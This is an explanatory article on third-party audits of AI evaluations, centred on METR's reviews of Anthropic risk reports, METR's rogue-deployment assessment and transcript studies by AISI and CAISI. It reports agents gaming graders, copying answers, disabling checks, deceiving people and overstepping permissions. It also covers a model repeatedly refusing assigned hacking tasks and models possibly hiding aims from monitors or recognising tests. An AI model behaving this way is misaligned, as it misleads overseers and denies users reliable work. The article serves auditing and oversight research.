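# Third-party audits of AI evaluations and how far their summaries can be trusted

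## What an AI evaluation audit is, and how a verdict is made

In an AI evaluation audit, an organisation outside the company that built an AI model examines how the model behaves under test or what the company claims about its own tests. The result usually reaches the public as a short conclusion: a paragraph in a system card (the document a developer publishes with a new model), a blog post, or a few pages condensed from a longer confidential report. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that such test results shape decisions about release, funding and deployment. Most people who rely on the results never see the records behind them.

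### Evaluations, transcripts and tokens

*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, defines an evaluation as a test in which someone gives an AI system an input and applies a grading rule to its output. An evaluation of a chatbot may consist of one question and one answer. Many audits now concern agents, which are models that work in a loop. The model writes a step, calls a tool such as a web browser or a command line, receives the tool's output and writes the next step, until it submits an answer or hits a limit.

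The harness is the software around the model. It supplies the prompts and tools, handles memory and retries, and grades the result, though Kirgis and colleagues call the prompts and tools a "scaffold" and use "harness" only for the hosting and grading, while Anthropic calls both parts harnesses. Any score reflects both the model and the harness, so a capable model can fail because somebody forgot to give it a tool.

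A transcript is the record of one run. It contains the instructions, the model's messages and reasoning, its tool calls and whatever the tools returned. The reasoning the model writes before it answers or acts is called the chain of thought. Logs are all the records of an evaluation: the transcripts, the configuration, the material sent to the grader and the grader's decisions.

In an invented example, a model is told to fix a website's login page, which accepts an empty password, without changing the test files. The transcript opens with these instructions and a list of tools. The model writes that the code probably lacks a check for an empty field, and requests the login file. The tool returns 300 lines of code, all of which are added to the transcript. The model runs the project's tests and two fail, so the error messages are added too. It then writes that the project folder includes a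 version history, which might contain the official repair. It searches the history, finds the repair, copies it and reruns the tests, which now pass. In its last message, the model claims to have diagnosed and fixed the fault. The grader, a script that runs the same two tests, records a pass.

The pass is accurate, since the security hole is closed. But it doesn't show whether the model can find and repair security faults, and a reader would have to get as far as the search of the version history to discover that. Kirgis and colleagues report that real agents have taken this shortcut too.

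The invented run might come to five thousand tokens, the word fragments in which models read and write. Real runs can involve thousands of actions and millions of tokens. Most of those tokens are repeated input, because the model keeps nothing between calls and the harness has to send it the whole transcript at every step. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, a run of 100 steps leaves a transcript of 100,000 tokens, about the length of a novel, but the model has processed 1,000 + 2,000 + … + 100,000 tokens, just over 5 million. In general, *n* steps of *a* tokens each add up to *a* × *n*(*n* + 1)/2 tokens processed, so doubling the number of steps roughly quadruples the total. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found that coding agents used about 3,500 times as many tokens as a single-round reasoning problem and 1,200 times as many as a coding chat, mainly because of this repeated input.

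A token count therefore overstates how much a human would have to read, but the actual amount is still large. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) gives a worked example in which an agent attempted each of 40 hacking challenges ten times, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. That makes 400 transcripts and at most one billion tokens. If every attempt had used its full allowance and nine-tenths of the total was repeated context, the rest would still be around 75 million words, or some 5,000 hours of reading.

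### Three activities that share a name

People use "audit" for at least three different activities, and a verdict from one of them says little about the others.

In independent testing, the auditor runs its own tests on the developer's model. It chooses the method and watches the runs, but it can test only the version of the model that the developer supplies. Before releasing GPT-5, for instance, OpenAI gave several outside groups early versions of the model to test for skills such as hacking and tendencies such as deceiving its overseers. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (OpenAI, 2025) describes the arrangement.

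In a methodology review, the auditor checks tests the developer has run. OpenAI asked for one in 2025 when it released gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download and retrain. The worry was that a malicious user could retrain it into a dangerous assistant for biology or hacking. OpenAI did that retraining itself, saying that few outsiders have the equipment, and showed its methods and results to outside assessors over several weeks. It adopted some of their recommendations and gave reasons for rejecting others. Such reviewers can spot a badly designed experiment, but they depend on the developer for the data.

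Lastly, an auditor may review the developer's argument that risk is low. The developer bases this argument on test results, safeguards and deployment plans, and the auditor judges whether the conclusion follows. In October 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI agents, published such a review of Anthropic's first report on the risk that its models might sabotage work from within. An argument can pass such a review even if nobody outside the company has repeated the measurements behind it.

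*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "evaluation" for measuring a property of a system or a company, "verification" for confirming that a specific claim is true, and "assessment" for work that involves either or both. It reserves "audit" for a systematic, evidence-based examination that assures outsiders that stated information is accurate or that a company meets a standard. It also calls for auditors of the leading developers to have deep access to non-public information. On that definition, the paper said in January 2026, auditing of the most advanced AI did not yet exist. Most news reports and company pledges use "auditor" more loosely, to mean any organisation outside the developer that tests a model or checks the developer's claims about it.

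### The auditors and their short history

The field is small. Brundage and colleagues estimate that it employs a few hundred people full time, most of them at a handful of nonprofits and government institutes. The names that recur are these:

- METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) studies the most advanced agents to learn whether their developers are on track to lose control of them.
- Apollo Research concentrates on deception, including whether a model might covertly work against its developer.
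- The UK AI Security Institute is a government body with more than 100 technical staff, and publishes more about its methods than most government testers do.
- The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is its American counterpart, with substantially fewer resources.
- Transluce, a nonprofit, emphasises tests that look at the computations inside a model as well as at its output.
- Redwood Research, also a nonprofit, works on the risk that humans lose control of AI systems.
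- SecureBio, another nonprofit, measures what models can do in biology.
- AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, works on how audits should be done; Brundage is based there.

In an early case of outside testing, OpenAI let the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research nonprofit, try out early versions of GPT-4 before its release in March 2023 to see whether the model could copy itself and acquire resources on its own. ARC also tested Anthropic's Claude. Later that year, its evaluation team became a separate organisation called METR. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* says METR should not be considered to have "audited" GPT-4 or Claude, because the work consisted of informal pilots or research collaborations under a non-disclosure agreement.

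Then, in 2024, nine countries and the European Commission formed a network of government AI safety institutes. The British and American institutes have tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's models before release. By 2025 auditors were also examining the developers' own evidence, in the gpt-oss and sabotage reviews. In March 2026 METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents.

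In the autumn of 2026, after OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, Anthropic publicly pledged to admit embedded evaluators, outside auditors who work inside the company with access to its systems and staff. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same pledge on 12 September. At the end of that month, executives of six companies signed a voluntary White House document that includes a promise to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that in November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR and Transluce, and with Goodfire, whose researchers will analyse models during training. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of partners but argued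 that the terms fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised.

### From the run to the reader

A chain of eight links connects a test to the person who reads about it: run, record, selection, reading, finding, report, redaction and reader. Information is lost at every link.

Much of what an audit could examine is excluded before the run starts. An auditor can try only so many tasks, with a particular harness, on the version of the model that the developer provides. Apollo Research complains in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that until recently this was often the final version, provided shortly before release. Auditors therefore didn't test what earlier versions did inside the company. Short deadlines further reduce the number of tasks. NPR reported that SecureBio had four business days with OpenAI's Astra model and narrowed its assessment.

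The record contains only what the harness was set to save. It normally omits the model's internal computations and may also omit its chain of thought. OpenAI gave several testers of GPT-5 direct access to the chain of thought, but Brundage and colleagues describe such access as rare and limited. Even the instructions can be hard to recover, because the task, the harness and the model's provider each supply part of them. A transcript also does not prove what happened outside it. In Anthropic's example, an agent can write that it has booked a flight when the airline's database contains no reservation.

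Next, someone chooses which transcripts to read. Dubois and colleagues first filter out empty and incomplete runs. Since reading everything is impractical, they then suggest taking a random or deliberate sample, and reading some transcripts in full and others only at the start and end. In the invented login run, the search of the version history is in the middle, so a reader who checked only the start and end would miss it.

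A reader gives each chosen transcript a few labels. The reader may be a person or another language model following written rules, and either one mostly finds what the question asks for. If the question about the login run is whether the agent refused the task, the correct label is "no refusal", and the copied repair does not appear in the data.

The finding then summarizes the labels in a number or a sentence. This requires choosing how to count repeated attempts, a choice outsiders seldom notice. If a model succeeds in 75% of attempts at a task and tries three times, the chance that all three attempts succeed is 0.75³, about 42%. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.25³, about 98%. The lower number matters to a customer who needs reliability, and the higher one to someone worried about a hacker who can keep trying. If a summary gives one number without the rule used to calculate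 it, readers can't work out the other.

Audit reports tend to leave out the method. Brundage and colleagues found that system cards often mention outside testers only in general terms and sometimes do not name them. More information is lost to redaction, its removal before publication, usually at the developer's request. After METR and Redwood Research examined OpenAI's internal monitoring in the summer of 2026, OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public got a broad summary. OpenAI had the right to remove sensitive details from the summary, and the two groups could not independently disclose what it removed, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

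Finally, readers may forget a verdict's qualifications even when they are published. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gave the verdict in one sentence, which said that ARC had found the versions it evaluated "ineffective at the autonomous replication task based on preliminary experiments". ARC could not fine-tune those versions (train them further) for the task. OpenAI released a later version with improvements, such as a longer working memory, that were relevant to some of the earlier versions' weaknesses. The report disclosed all of this. A reader who remembers only that outside experts tested GPT-4 and found it could not replicate has forgotten these qualifications and applied the verdict to a model that ARC's result did not cover.

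## What auditors check and what they take on the developer's word

Audits mix verified and attested evidence. Verified evidence is what the auditor has observed for itself or checked against a source the developer did not control. Attested evidence is what the auditor accepts on the developer's word, so it is only as good as the developer's honesty and record-keeping. A reader can't tell from the verdict how much of each kind went into it.

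Between October 2025 and May 2026, METR published reviews of three arguments by Anthropic that its models posed little risk. In May 2026 it also published an assessment of four companies, whose models it tested itself. METR recorded what it received and where it disagreed, so readers can tell fairly well which evidence behind each verdict it checked and which it took on the developer's word.

### Three purposes of an outside assessment

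The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a guide from an association of AI developers, gives three purposes for such assessments. Confirmation means checking whether the developer carried out its own assessment properly and whether the results support its conclusions. Robustness means examining the same safety claims by other methods that the assessor chooses, such as writing new tests or attacking the model's safeguards as a criminal would. Supplementation means providing skills or staff the developer lacks, for example by having a biosecurity specialist design a test.

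The work involved in confirming a developer's claims varies widely. In replication testing, the assessor runs the developer's tests again. The Forum reports that this often exposes coding mistakes, biased scoring, or results that change substantially when the prompt changes slightly. It is also expensive, and it may require a nearly identical model and complete documentation. In a methodology review, like the one OpenAI sought for gpt-oss, the assessor might check whether questions about pathogens measure the ability to make a weapon or only knowledge of microbiology. This kind of review can't catch errors that appear only when the test runs. A holistic review, the Forum's term for a review of the developer's safety argument, relies on documents that describe how a system should work, which may differ from how it does work.

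### What documents, answers and interviews can establish

The October 2025 case concerned sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own initiative and that contribute to a later catastrophe. For instance, a model might secretly weaken safety research or corrupt the data used to train its successor. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that this risk from the company's deployed models was very low but not fully negligible.

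METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was low. Over about two months, METR read the unredacted report, an internal critique of it, sample data from Anthropic's alignment tests (tests of whether a model pursues aims its developer did not intend), and internal evidence on how autonomous Opus 4 was. It also questioned the company in writing and in interviews.

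An unredacted report lets an auditor judge whether the argument holds together and whether the public version represents it fairly. METR could assure readers that the redactions were small, that Anthropic had marked each one in place, and that only one group mattered to METR's own assessment. That group concerned "effective compute", an estimate of how much computation a model's performance would have required had training methods stayed the same. The estimate mattered because, if Opus 4 was a modest step up from its predecessor, experience with the predecessor would be evidence about Opus 4. METR saw Anthropic's estimates and learned how the company had made them, but could not directly verify them and so relied on Anthropic's word that they were accurate.

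Auditors can ask a company to commit to specific claims in writing. METR gave Anthropic a checklist of ten assumptions that METR's analysis would depend on, including that nobody had trained the model to conceal a dangerous capability and that nobody had seen it trying to do badly on tests. METR also asked Anthropic to let employees read the company's answers, so that anyone who knew an answer was wrong could object. Anthropic completed the checklist, though METR could not publish the responses. Several of the assumptions concern what the company knows, such as that there is "no known reason" to think the model's written reasoning is misleading. An auditor who gets a yes to that learns that whoever answered knew of no reason, but not how hard anyone had looked.

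METR asked Anthropic how much its training had penalized the model for writing down bad intentions, because a model trained this way may learn to leave them out of its chain of thought and still act on them. Anthropic first indicated that the amount of such pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked into it further, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. This shows the value of follow-up questions, but it is also a reason for caution about the answers that nobody followed up, since a cooperating company gave a doubtful answer to an important question and found the problem only when it went back to check.

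Interviews offer some protection against this if the employee has not seen the official answers. Anthropic called for volunteers on its internal messaging system and allowed METR to contact them and other employees privately. By the time of publication, METR had interviewed one person, whose account was not substantially inconsistent with the checklist. One interview is weak evidence. Suppose one employee in ten knew of a problem and everyone would speak frankly if asked. Interviewing one random employee would uncover the problem 10% of the time, and the auditor would need 22 interviews for a 90% chance of hearing about it, because 1 − 0.9²² ≈ 0.90.

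Even 22 honest interviews would not replace examining the tests. In the hypothetical login run, the developer's report would include the pass, staff would confirm it in writing, and an employee interviewed alone would confirm it in good faith. Only someone who read the transcript, or reran the test and read the new transcript, would learn that the repair was copied. Written answers and interviews show what people at the company believe, and those people may not have read the transcript.

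METR recorded its disagreements with Anthropic's report and sorted them by severity. A minor issue was very unlikely to change the report's conclusion, a significant issue made part of the argument meaningfully uncertain, and a critical issue would probably change the conclusion. An early draft of the review listed six significant and 17 minor issues. Anthropic revised its report in response, and the published review listed three significant and nine minor ones. Two of the remaining significant issues concerned deception. METR thought that Opus 4 might conceal bad aims without first reasoning about it in writing, and that it might recognise tests more easily than Anthropic allowed. The third was that Anthropic had not explained how it judged the difficulty of sabotaging safety research or training data. METR still agreed with the conclusion, partly because Opus 4's abilities were so limited.

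### Objections that private messages settled

Anthropic made a similar argument for a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) drew on the unredacted report, a draft of another internal critique, and Anthropic's replies to more than two dozen questions. METR marked where a private reply had led it to soften or drop an objection, which makes the review unusually useful for distinguishing evidence METR verified from evidence Anthropic only attested to.

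In one case, METR wanted to know whether agents put a decision to cheat into their written reasoning. It said Anthropic could find out by analysing transcripts from a test built around impossible tasks. Anthropic replied that the agents generally do reason about their cheating on that test, and METR withdrew the objection. The reply may well be correct, but METR relied on a sentence from Anthropic, which held the transcripts containing the evidence.

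Another objection concerned Anthropic's training environments, the simulated tasks in which a model learns by trial and error. Anthropic had used a language model to scan them for tasks that reward seeking power. METR considered the published account of this scan inadequate, and Anthropic sent it more information about the results, further scans and some human checks. Anthropic also disclosed that the scan had failed to run on 4% of the environments, which its staff had then given a basic review. METR downgraded its objection from significant to minor. It had more evidence than a bare assurance, but Anthropic had done all of the scanning and checking.

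Private information could also make a result look less well supported. Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 was significantly better than earlier models at completing a suspicious side task without attracting attention, when instructed to do so. It then told METR privately that these experiments had methodological problems and that the model's true performance was probably lower. METR became slightly less worried about that ability. It also became slightly more inclined to expect undetected problems in the report's other experiments, which seems right. Replication is meant to find such problems, but METR learned of these because Anthropic chose to mention them.

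METR had some evidence of its own from measuring Opus 4.6's time horizon (the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete half the time). It had found 19 runs in which the model cheated, against five for the earlier Opus 4.5, though it had used different infrastructure for the two models and searched for cheating in different ways, so the counts are only loosely comparable. On a separate set of long programming tasks, Opus 4.6 cheated in more than 10% of runs.

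These counts supported one of the review's two main objections, that if Opus 4.6 misbehaved in small ways that Anthropic's alignment assessment had missed, it might also misbehave in worse ways that nobody had caught. The model might also recognise staged scenarios and change its behaviour in them, a possibility Anthropic had not studied in enough depth. METR's other main objection was that Anthropic had very little evidence about the limits of the model's abilities. METR rated its agreement as "uncertain" on the claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the assessment.

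Overall, METR still agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low but not negligible. It added that it would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident. Anthropic then revised its report. METR's second *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers the revision and drops two of the eight significant issues and six minor ones. METR published both reviews and recommends the earlier one because it covers the report as METR first received it (METR, 2026).

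### Agreeing with the conclusion and rejecting the evidence

The third review concerned the risk that AI could take over research and development and so speed up the arrival of dangerous technologies, including more powerful AI. Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was not close to doing this because it could not easily replace the company's entry-level researchers. Most of the tests meant to measure this had become too easy for the model, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. According to the published account, none of them believed the model met the threshold.

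METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) criticised this survey. The crucial question was whether modest improvements to the software around Opus 4.6 could make it a substitute for an entry-level researcher within three months. The most sceptical answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 employees had privately put the chance at 40%, they would still all have been counted as not believing it. Such a result can't support the conclusion that a risk is very low.

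Five of the 16 had at first given a different answer. Three had thought such a substitute likely, and two had thought it was already possible. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify what they meant. It did not ask the other 11 to clarify, so the follow-up could only lower the number of worried employees. METR had no particular reason to think that the company had pressed anyone hard, but it had seen only summaries of the conversations.

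METR also learned from Anthropic that one of the five had never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. Anthropic judged that this person had been "clearly answering something different" and counted the missing answer as a no. An accurate result would have been that 15 employees put the chance below 50% and one did not say. Readers of the risk report could not have discovered this, and METR found out only because it asked and Anthropic told it.

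METR also objected to the argument itself, because an AI that ran every experiment while humans only chose the direction could speed up progress enormously without meeting Anthropic's standard of full automation. Anthropic had also assumed that the danger would appear first in AI research. METR thought this likely but said it lacked the expertise in biology and cybersecurity to investigate it in depth.

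METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion of Anthropic's original report if it had relied solely on the evidence there. It agreed because of its own tests of the model and because months of public use had produced no credible reports that the model had automated a dangerous field of science. The summary "METR agrees that the risk is very low" would be true, but readers would naturally take it to mean, wrongly, that METR had found Anthropic's case convincing.

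METR (2026) also has two versions. The original's summary lists the miscounted answer as a significant issue. In the updated version, METR expects Anthropic to correct the count, so it reports no issues in the summary with how the company presented the evidence and moves the miscount to a footnote and an appendix. METR recommends the original, as it did for Opus 4.6.

### When the auditor runs the tests

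METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) came closer to an independent investigation. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chain of thought, along with unpublished information about how they used AI and how quickly it was improving. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies decided which of their unpublished information METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report, which the companies had no right to veto.

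The report examines whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR considered the agents' means (what they could do), motive (whether they might try) and opportunity (whether the companies' safeguards would let them succeed). It concluded that the agents of February and March 2026 plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one highly robust. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), this means they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one going against a determined effort to shut it down.

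METR largely verified the evidence on means. It used six benchmarks, four of them its own, and set the agents eight open-ended challenges, from hacking METR's infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight. One of the benchmarks, MirrorCode, requires an agent to recreate a complex program without seeing its source code, and current agents could finish some tasks that would take a person weeks. They did much worse on challenges that required strategic judgment or stealth. METR also relied on the companies for information about how they used agents internally. An outsider can do little to check that the model a company supplies is its most capable one.

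To assess motive, METR gathered real incidents of misbehaviour from public documents, its own tests and private reports by the companies. It found that agents with hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their permissions to finish the task, or appear to. Outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no case in which an agent had done something egregious to gain long-term power. A few well-documented incidents are enough to show that agents sometimes deceive people. The second finding is weaker because it depends on how thorough the search was, and METR could not search the companies' internal records for incidents that the companies had missed or had not passed on.

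METR discloses several compromises. Any company could have left silently before it approved the release of its information, so a reader can't tell whether a fifth one started and withdrew. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that had little bearing on its main conclusions, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It says that it stands by its conclusions and that this access allowed it to state a limit on the risk without the caveats that earlier projects had needed. The capability tests do seem to justify more confidence than a review of documents. The evidence about what happens inside the companies is harder to judge, since so much of it came from them.

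METR's access has varied since then. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal report for their October 2026 *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they described as "relatively lightweight". The following month, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on far more material. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said this included benchmark scores for unreleased models and interviews with researchers, in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

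The numbers from that assessment show how much the kind of evidence can matter. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, employees who used the best internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. Benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. These figures don't contradict each other, because the first is about a person's output and the second is about how fast models improve, but a summary that quoted only the employees would leave a very different impression. The lower figure is not fully independent either, because it uses Anthropic's own index of capabilities.

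In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### Which purpose each audit served

By the Forum's definitions, the two sabotage reviews were confirmation, and mostly holistic review. METR examined whether Anthropic's evidence supported its conclusion. The cheating counts added a little robustness to the second review because METR had collected them with its own tests. The review of the research section was also confirmation, and centred on a methodology review of the survey. METR does not report replicating any Anthropic test in any of the three reviews.

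The Frontier Risk Report was mainly for robustness, since METR chose the question and many of the methods. None of the four was mainly for supplementation. A clearer example of that would be a biology test that SecureBio designed because a developer lacked the expertise.

| Audit | What went in | What METR confirmed itself | What it accepted from the developer | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
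| Sabotage review, Opus 4 and 4.1 (October 2025) | Unredacted report, internal critique, sample test data, checklist, written answers, one staff interview | Anthropic had marked its redactions and described them fairly; one employee's account fitted the checklist | Effective-compute estimates; the extent of training pressure on the chain of thought; the other checklist answers | Harms other than sabotage, such as helping novices make biological weapons |
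| Sabotage review, Opus 4.6 (March 2026) | Unredacted report, internal critique, replies to more than two dozen questions, METR's earlier tests | Time horizon; 19 cheating runs, against five for Opus 4.5 | Alignment test results; that agents generally reason about their cheating in writing; the review of unscanned training environments | Harms other than sabotage; whether Anthropic should have published what it told METR privately |
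| Automated research review (May 2026) | One section of the risk report, survey questions, summaries of follow-ups, internal monitoring results, METR's earlier tests | The survey's wording and answer options could not support the conclusion; METR's own tests pointed to low risk | The survey answers; what employees said in the follow-ups | The sections on chemical and biological weapons; models more capable than Opus 4.6 |
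| Frontier Risk Report (May 2026) | Internal models from four companies with raw chain of thought, unpublished company information, public documents | Performance on benchmarks and eight challenges; cheating in METR's own tests | That each model was the company's most capable; how companies used agents; incidents they reported privately | Agents after mid-March 2026; risks from customers' use; comparisons between companies |

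## What transcripts show that scores hide

Much of what METR could confirm for itself in those audits came from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for grading each attempt. The usual result is a pass rate, the share of attempts (or of tasks) that pass. Pass rates are easy to calculate and compare, but they leave out how the model reached each result. An auditor therefore can't tell from a pass rate alone whether the model has the ability in question, would be useful at work, or is safe to release.

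### Three inferences from a score

People who rely on a benchmark infer a model's capability from its score, then infer its real-world usefulness and its safety from that capability, according to Kirgis and colleagues. The researchers read hundreds of agent logs from well-known benchmarks, sorted the problems they found, and compared them with problems reported by METR, Apollo Research and the British and American institutes. All three inferences had been wrong in documented cases.

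Researchers gave web-browsing agents a benchmark of factual questions to answer through online research. Some agents came across the benchmark's data on a public website, wrote that they had found "a benchmark for testing AI systems", and copied the answers, so their scores overstated their skill at research. Scores can also be too low. A scoring bug in one of METR's task suites led to a 16% underestimate of Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance.

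SWE-bench shows why a capability score may not predict how useful a model is in practice. The benchmark uses real faults in open-source software and grades each repair by running tests. METR found that the software's maintainers would have rejected nearly half of the repairs that passed. Many of their objections concerned readability and the project's coding standards, which the tests don't measure.

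Pass rates can also hide safety problems. In another study, web agents had to follow a policy document while managing code repositories and online shops. They breached the policy in nearly 40% of the tasks they completed successfully, and the pass rate counted all of these as successes. The rate also doesn't show how serious failures are, since a coding agent that makes a small syntax error and one that deletes a whole branch of a project are each counted as one failure.

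### Errors in half of an airline benchmark

Kirgis and colleagues showed the value of transcripts using τ-Bench Airline, a benchmark from the company Sierra. An agent handles customer service for an airline, and another language model plays the customer. The agent has to talk with the customer, look up and change bookings in a database, and follow a written policy on matters such as refunds. The researchers analysed runs by 13 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on the benchmark's 50 tasks.

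Their score was pass^5, an estimate of the probability that an agent succeeds at a task five times out of five. Suppose a model attempts task *i* a total of *n*ᵢ times and succeeds *c*ᵢ times. The estimate for that task is the number of ways to pick five of the successes divided by the number of ways to pick five of the attempts, and the benchmark score is the average over all *T* tasks:

pass^5 = (1/*T*) × Σ C(*c*ᵢ, 5) / C(*n*ᵢ, 5)

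If a model succeeds in eight of ten attempts at a task, its estimated chance of succeeding five times in a row is 56/252, or 22%, because 56 of the 252 possible sets of five attempts contain only successes. Raising its 80% success rate to the fifth power would give 33%, but that method overstates reliability on average when there are only a few attempts.

To find faulty tasks, the researchers looked for tasks where fewer than 5% of all attempts succeeded or where the more capable agents did relatively worse. They used these patterns to write a rubric, a set of rules for deciding whether a transcript shows a given problem. Two language models applied the rubric to the transcripts, and the researchers then checked each task by hand.

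The audit found errors in 25 of the 50 tasks. In nine, the answer key contradicted the airline's policy, so an agent that obeyed the policy failed. In eight, the customer's instructions were ambiguous. In the other eight, the database or the grading was wrong. For example, one reservation's flight date differed from the date in the airline's database.

When the researchers removed the 25 faulty tasks, which made up half the benchmark, the average pass^5 of the 13 models rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. The models therefore averaged only about 1.6% on the faulty tasks (2 × 20.8 − 40.0), as one would expect if most of those tasks were practically impossible to pass.

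Kirgis and colleagues conclude that the original benchmark hid about half of the agents' capability. That conclusion is slightly too strong, because the new score doesn't show how the agents would do on repaired versions of the faulty tasks. The search for faulty tasks also favoured a higher score, because it began with tasks that agents nearly always failed. The rubric applied only to failed runs, so it could not detect runs that the grader had wrongly passed. Still, the list of 25 faulty tasks looks fairly solid. A team at Amazon had already examined the same benchmark and flagged 24 tasks, 20 of which are on the list. Kirgis and colleagues discovered that work only after they had finished their own.

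They also used the transcripts to ask whether an agent with a good score would do well at a real service desk, where customers try to talk staff into breaking the rules. In 13 of the 25 sound tasks, the simulated customer had instructions to push for something the policy forbids. A language model searched these transcripts for cases where the agent gave in and granted an improper credit, refund or upgrade. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had about the same pass^5, but GPT-4 Turbo was roughly four times as likely to give in. Thirteen tasks are too few to estimate that ratio precisely, but an airline that looked only at pass^5 would have had no reason to prefer either model.

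### Failures that did not show inability

A model may also fail because it will not try. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) examined this by testing nine models from two developers it called A and B. Each model attempted each of 71 hacking challenges ten times, producing 6,390 transcripts. To solve a challenge, the model had to find and submit a secret string called a flag. The newest model from each developer solved 55% of the challenges at least once, two to four times as many as models from early 2024.

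AISI's staff read a sample of failed transcripts from ten challenges and then measured features of the whole collection, such as transcript length. About 30% of the transcripts from one model, B4, ran to around 800 messages. In those transcripts, 95% of B4's messages were refusals such as "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that", so their length was not a sign of persistence. B4 typically typed its refusal into the tool for submitting flags. The harness then returned a message that the flag was wrong, and B4 refused again. It used the tool about 60,000 times in 710 attempts.

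How much the refusals lowered B4's score depends on how they were spread across the challenges. If B4 had refused three attempts in ten on every challenge, it would still have had seven real attempts at each, and the number of challenges it solved at least once might hardly have changed. If it refused every attempt at some challenges, the test did not measure its ability on those challenges. The evidence suggests the second case, because on seven of ten challenges that no model solved, B4 hardly used the two tools it needed for hacking. AISI concluded that it could not say whether B4 could solve the challenges it had not engaged with.

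Other models started work and then gave up. One wrote a letter to "My dearest friend" saying that the obstacles were insurmountable. Three more claimed that the task was impossible, asked for help or gave instructions to a user, although no human was taking part. AISI thinks that different prompts might have kept some of them working. Its figures for how often models gave up are rougher than those for B4's refusals, because a language model labelled messages from a small subset of the challenges and staff only spot-checked the labels.

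AISI's own short account of the study, *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, also omits a fault that AISI considered serious. It reports that one agent refused in 10% of its attempts and another set off the developer's policy-violation detector in 30%. In the full study, both figures seem to belong to the same model, B5, while B4's text contained a refusal in 30% of transcripts.

A test can also stop before a model has shown what it can do. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites another AISI hacking test in which raising the token limit from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the higher limit, so even the higher score was a lower bound on the model's ability.

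### Passes that models did not earn

In 2025 CAISI, the American institute, searched the transcripts of its past evaluations for cheating. Hamin and Edelman, who reported the results, define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the evaluator built it. By this definition, a model can cheat without breaking any stated rule. CAISI's *Background* explains that the evaluator's intention matters because it determines what the score is supposed to mean.

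The search turned up two kinds of cheating. In solution contamination, the model finds information that gives the answer away. On Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges from past competitions, GPT-5 searched the internet for competitors' write-ups and copied a flag from one. In grader gaming, the model satisfies the grader without doing the task. GPT-4o was supposed to send a server into an endless loop by exploiting a particular vulnerability. Instead, it flooded the server with random data until the server stopped responding, and the grader recorded a pass.

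| Benchmark | How models cheated | Share of transcripts with a pass due to cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Looked up flags and write-ups online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Looked up newer versions of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks or wrote code to suit the tests | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (CAISI's version) | Crashed the server without using the vulnerability | 4.8% |

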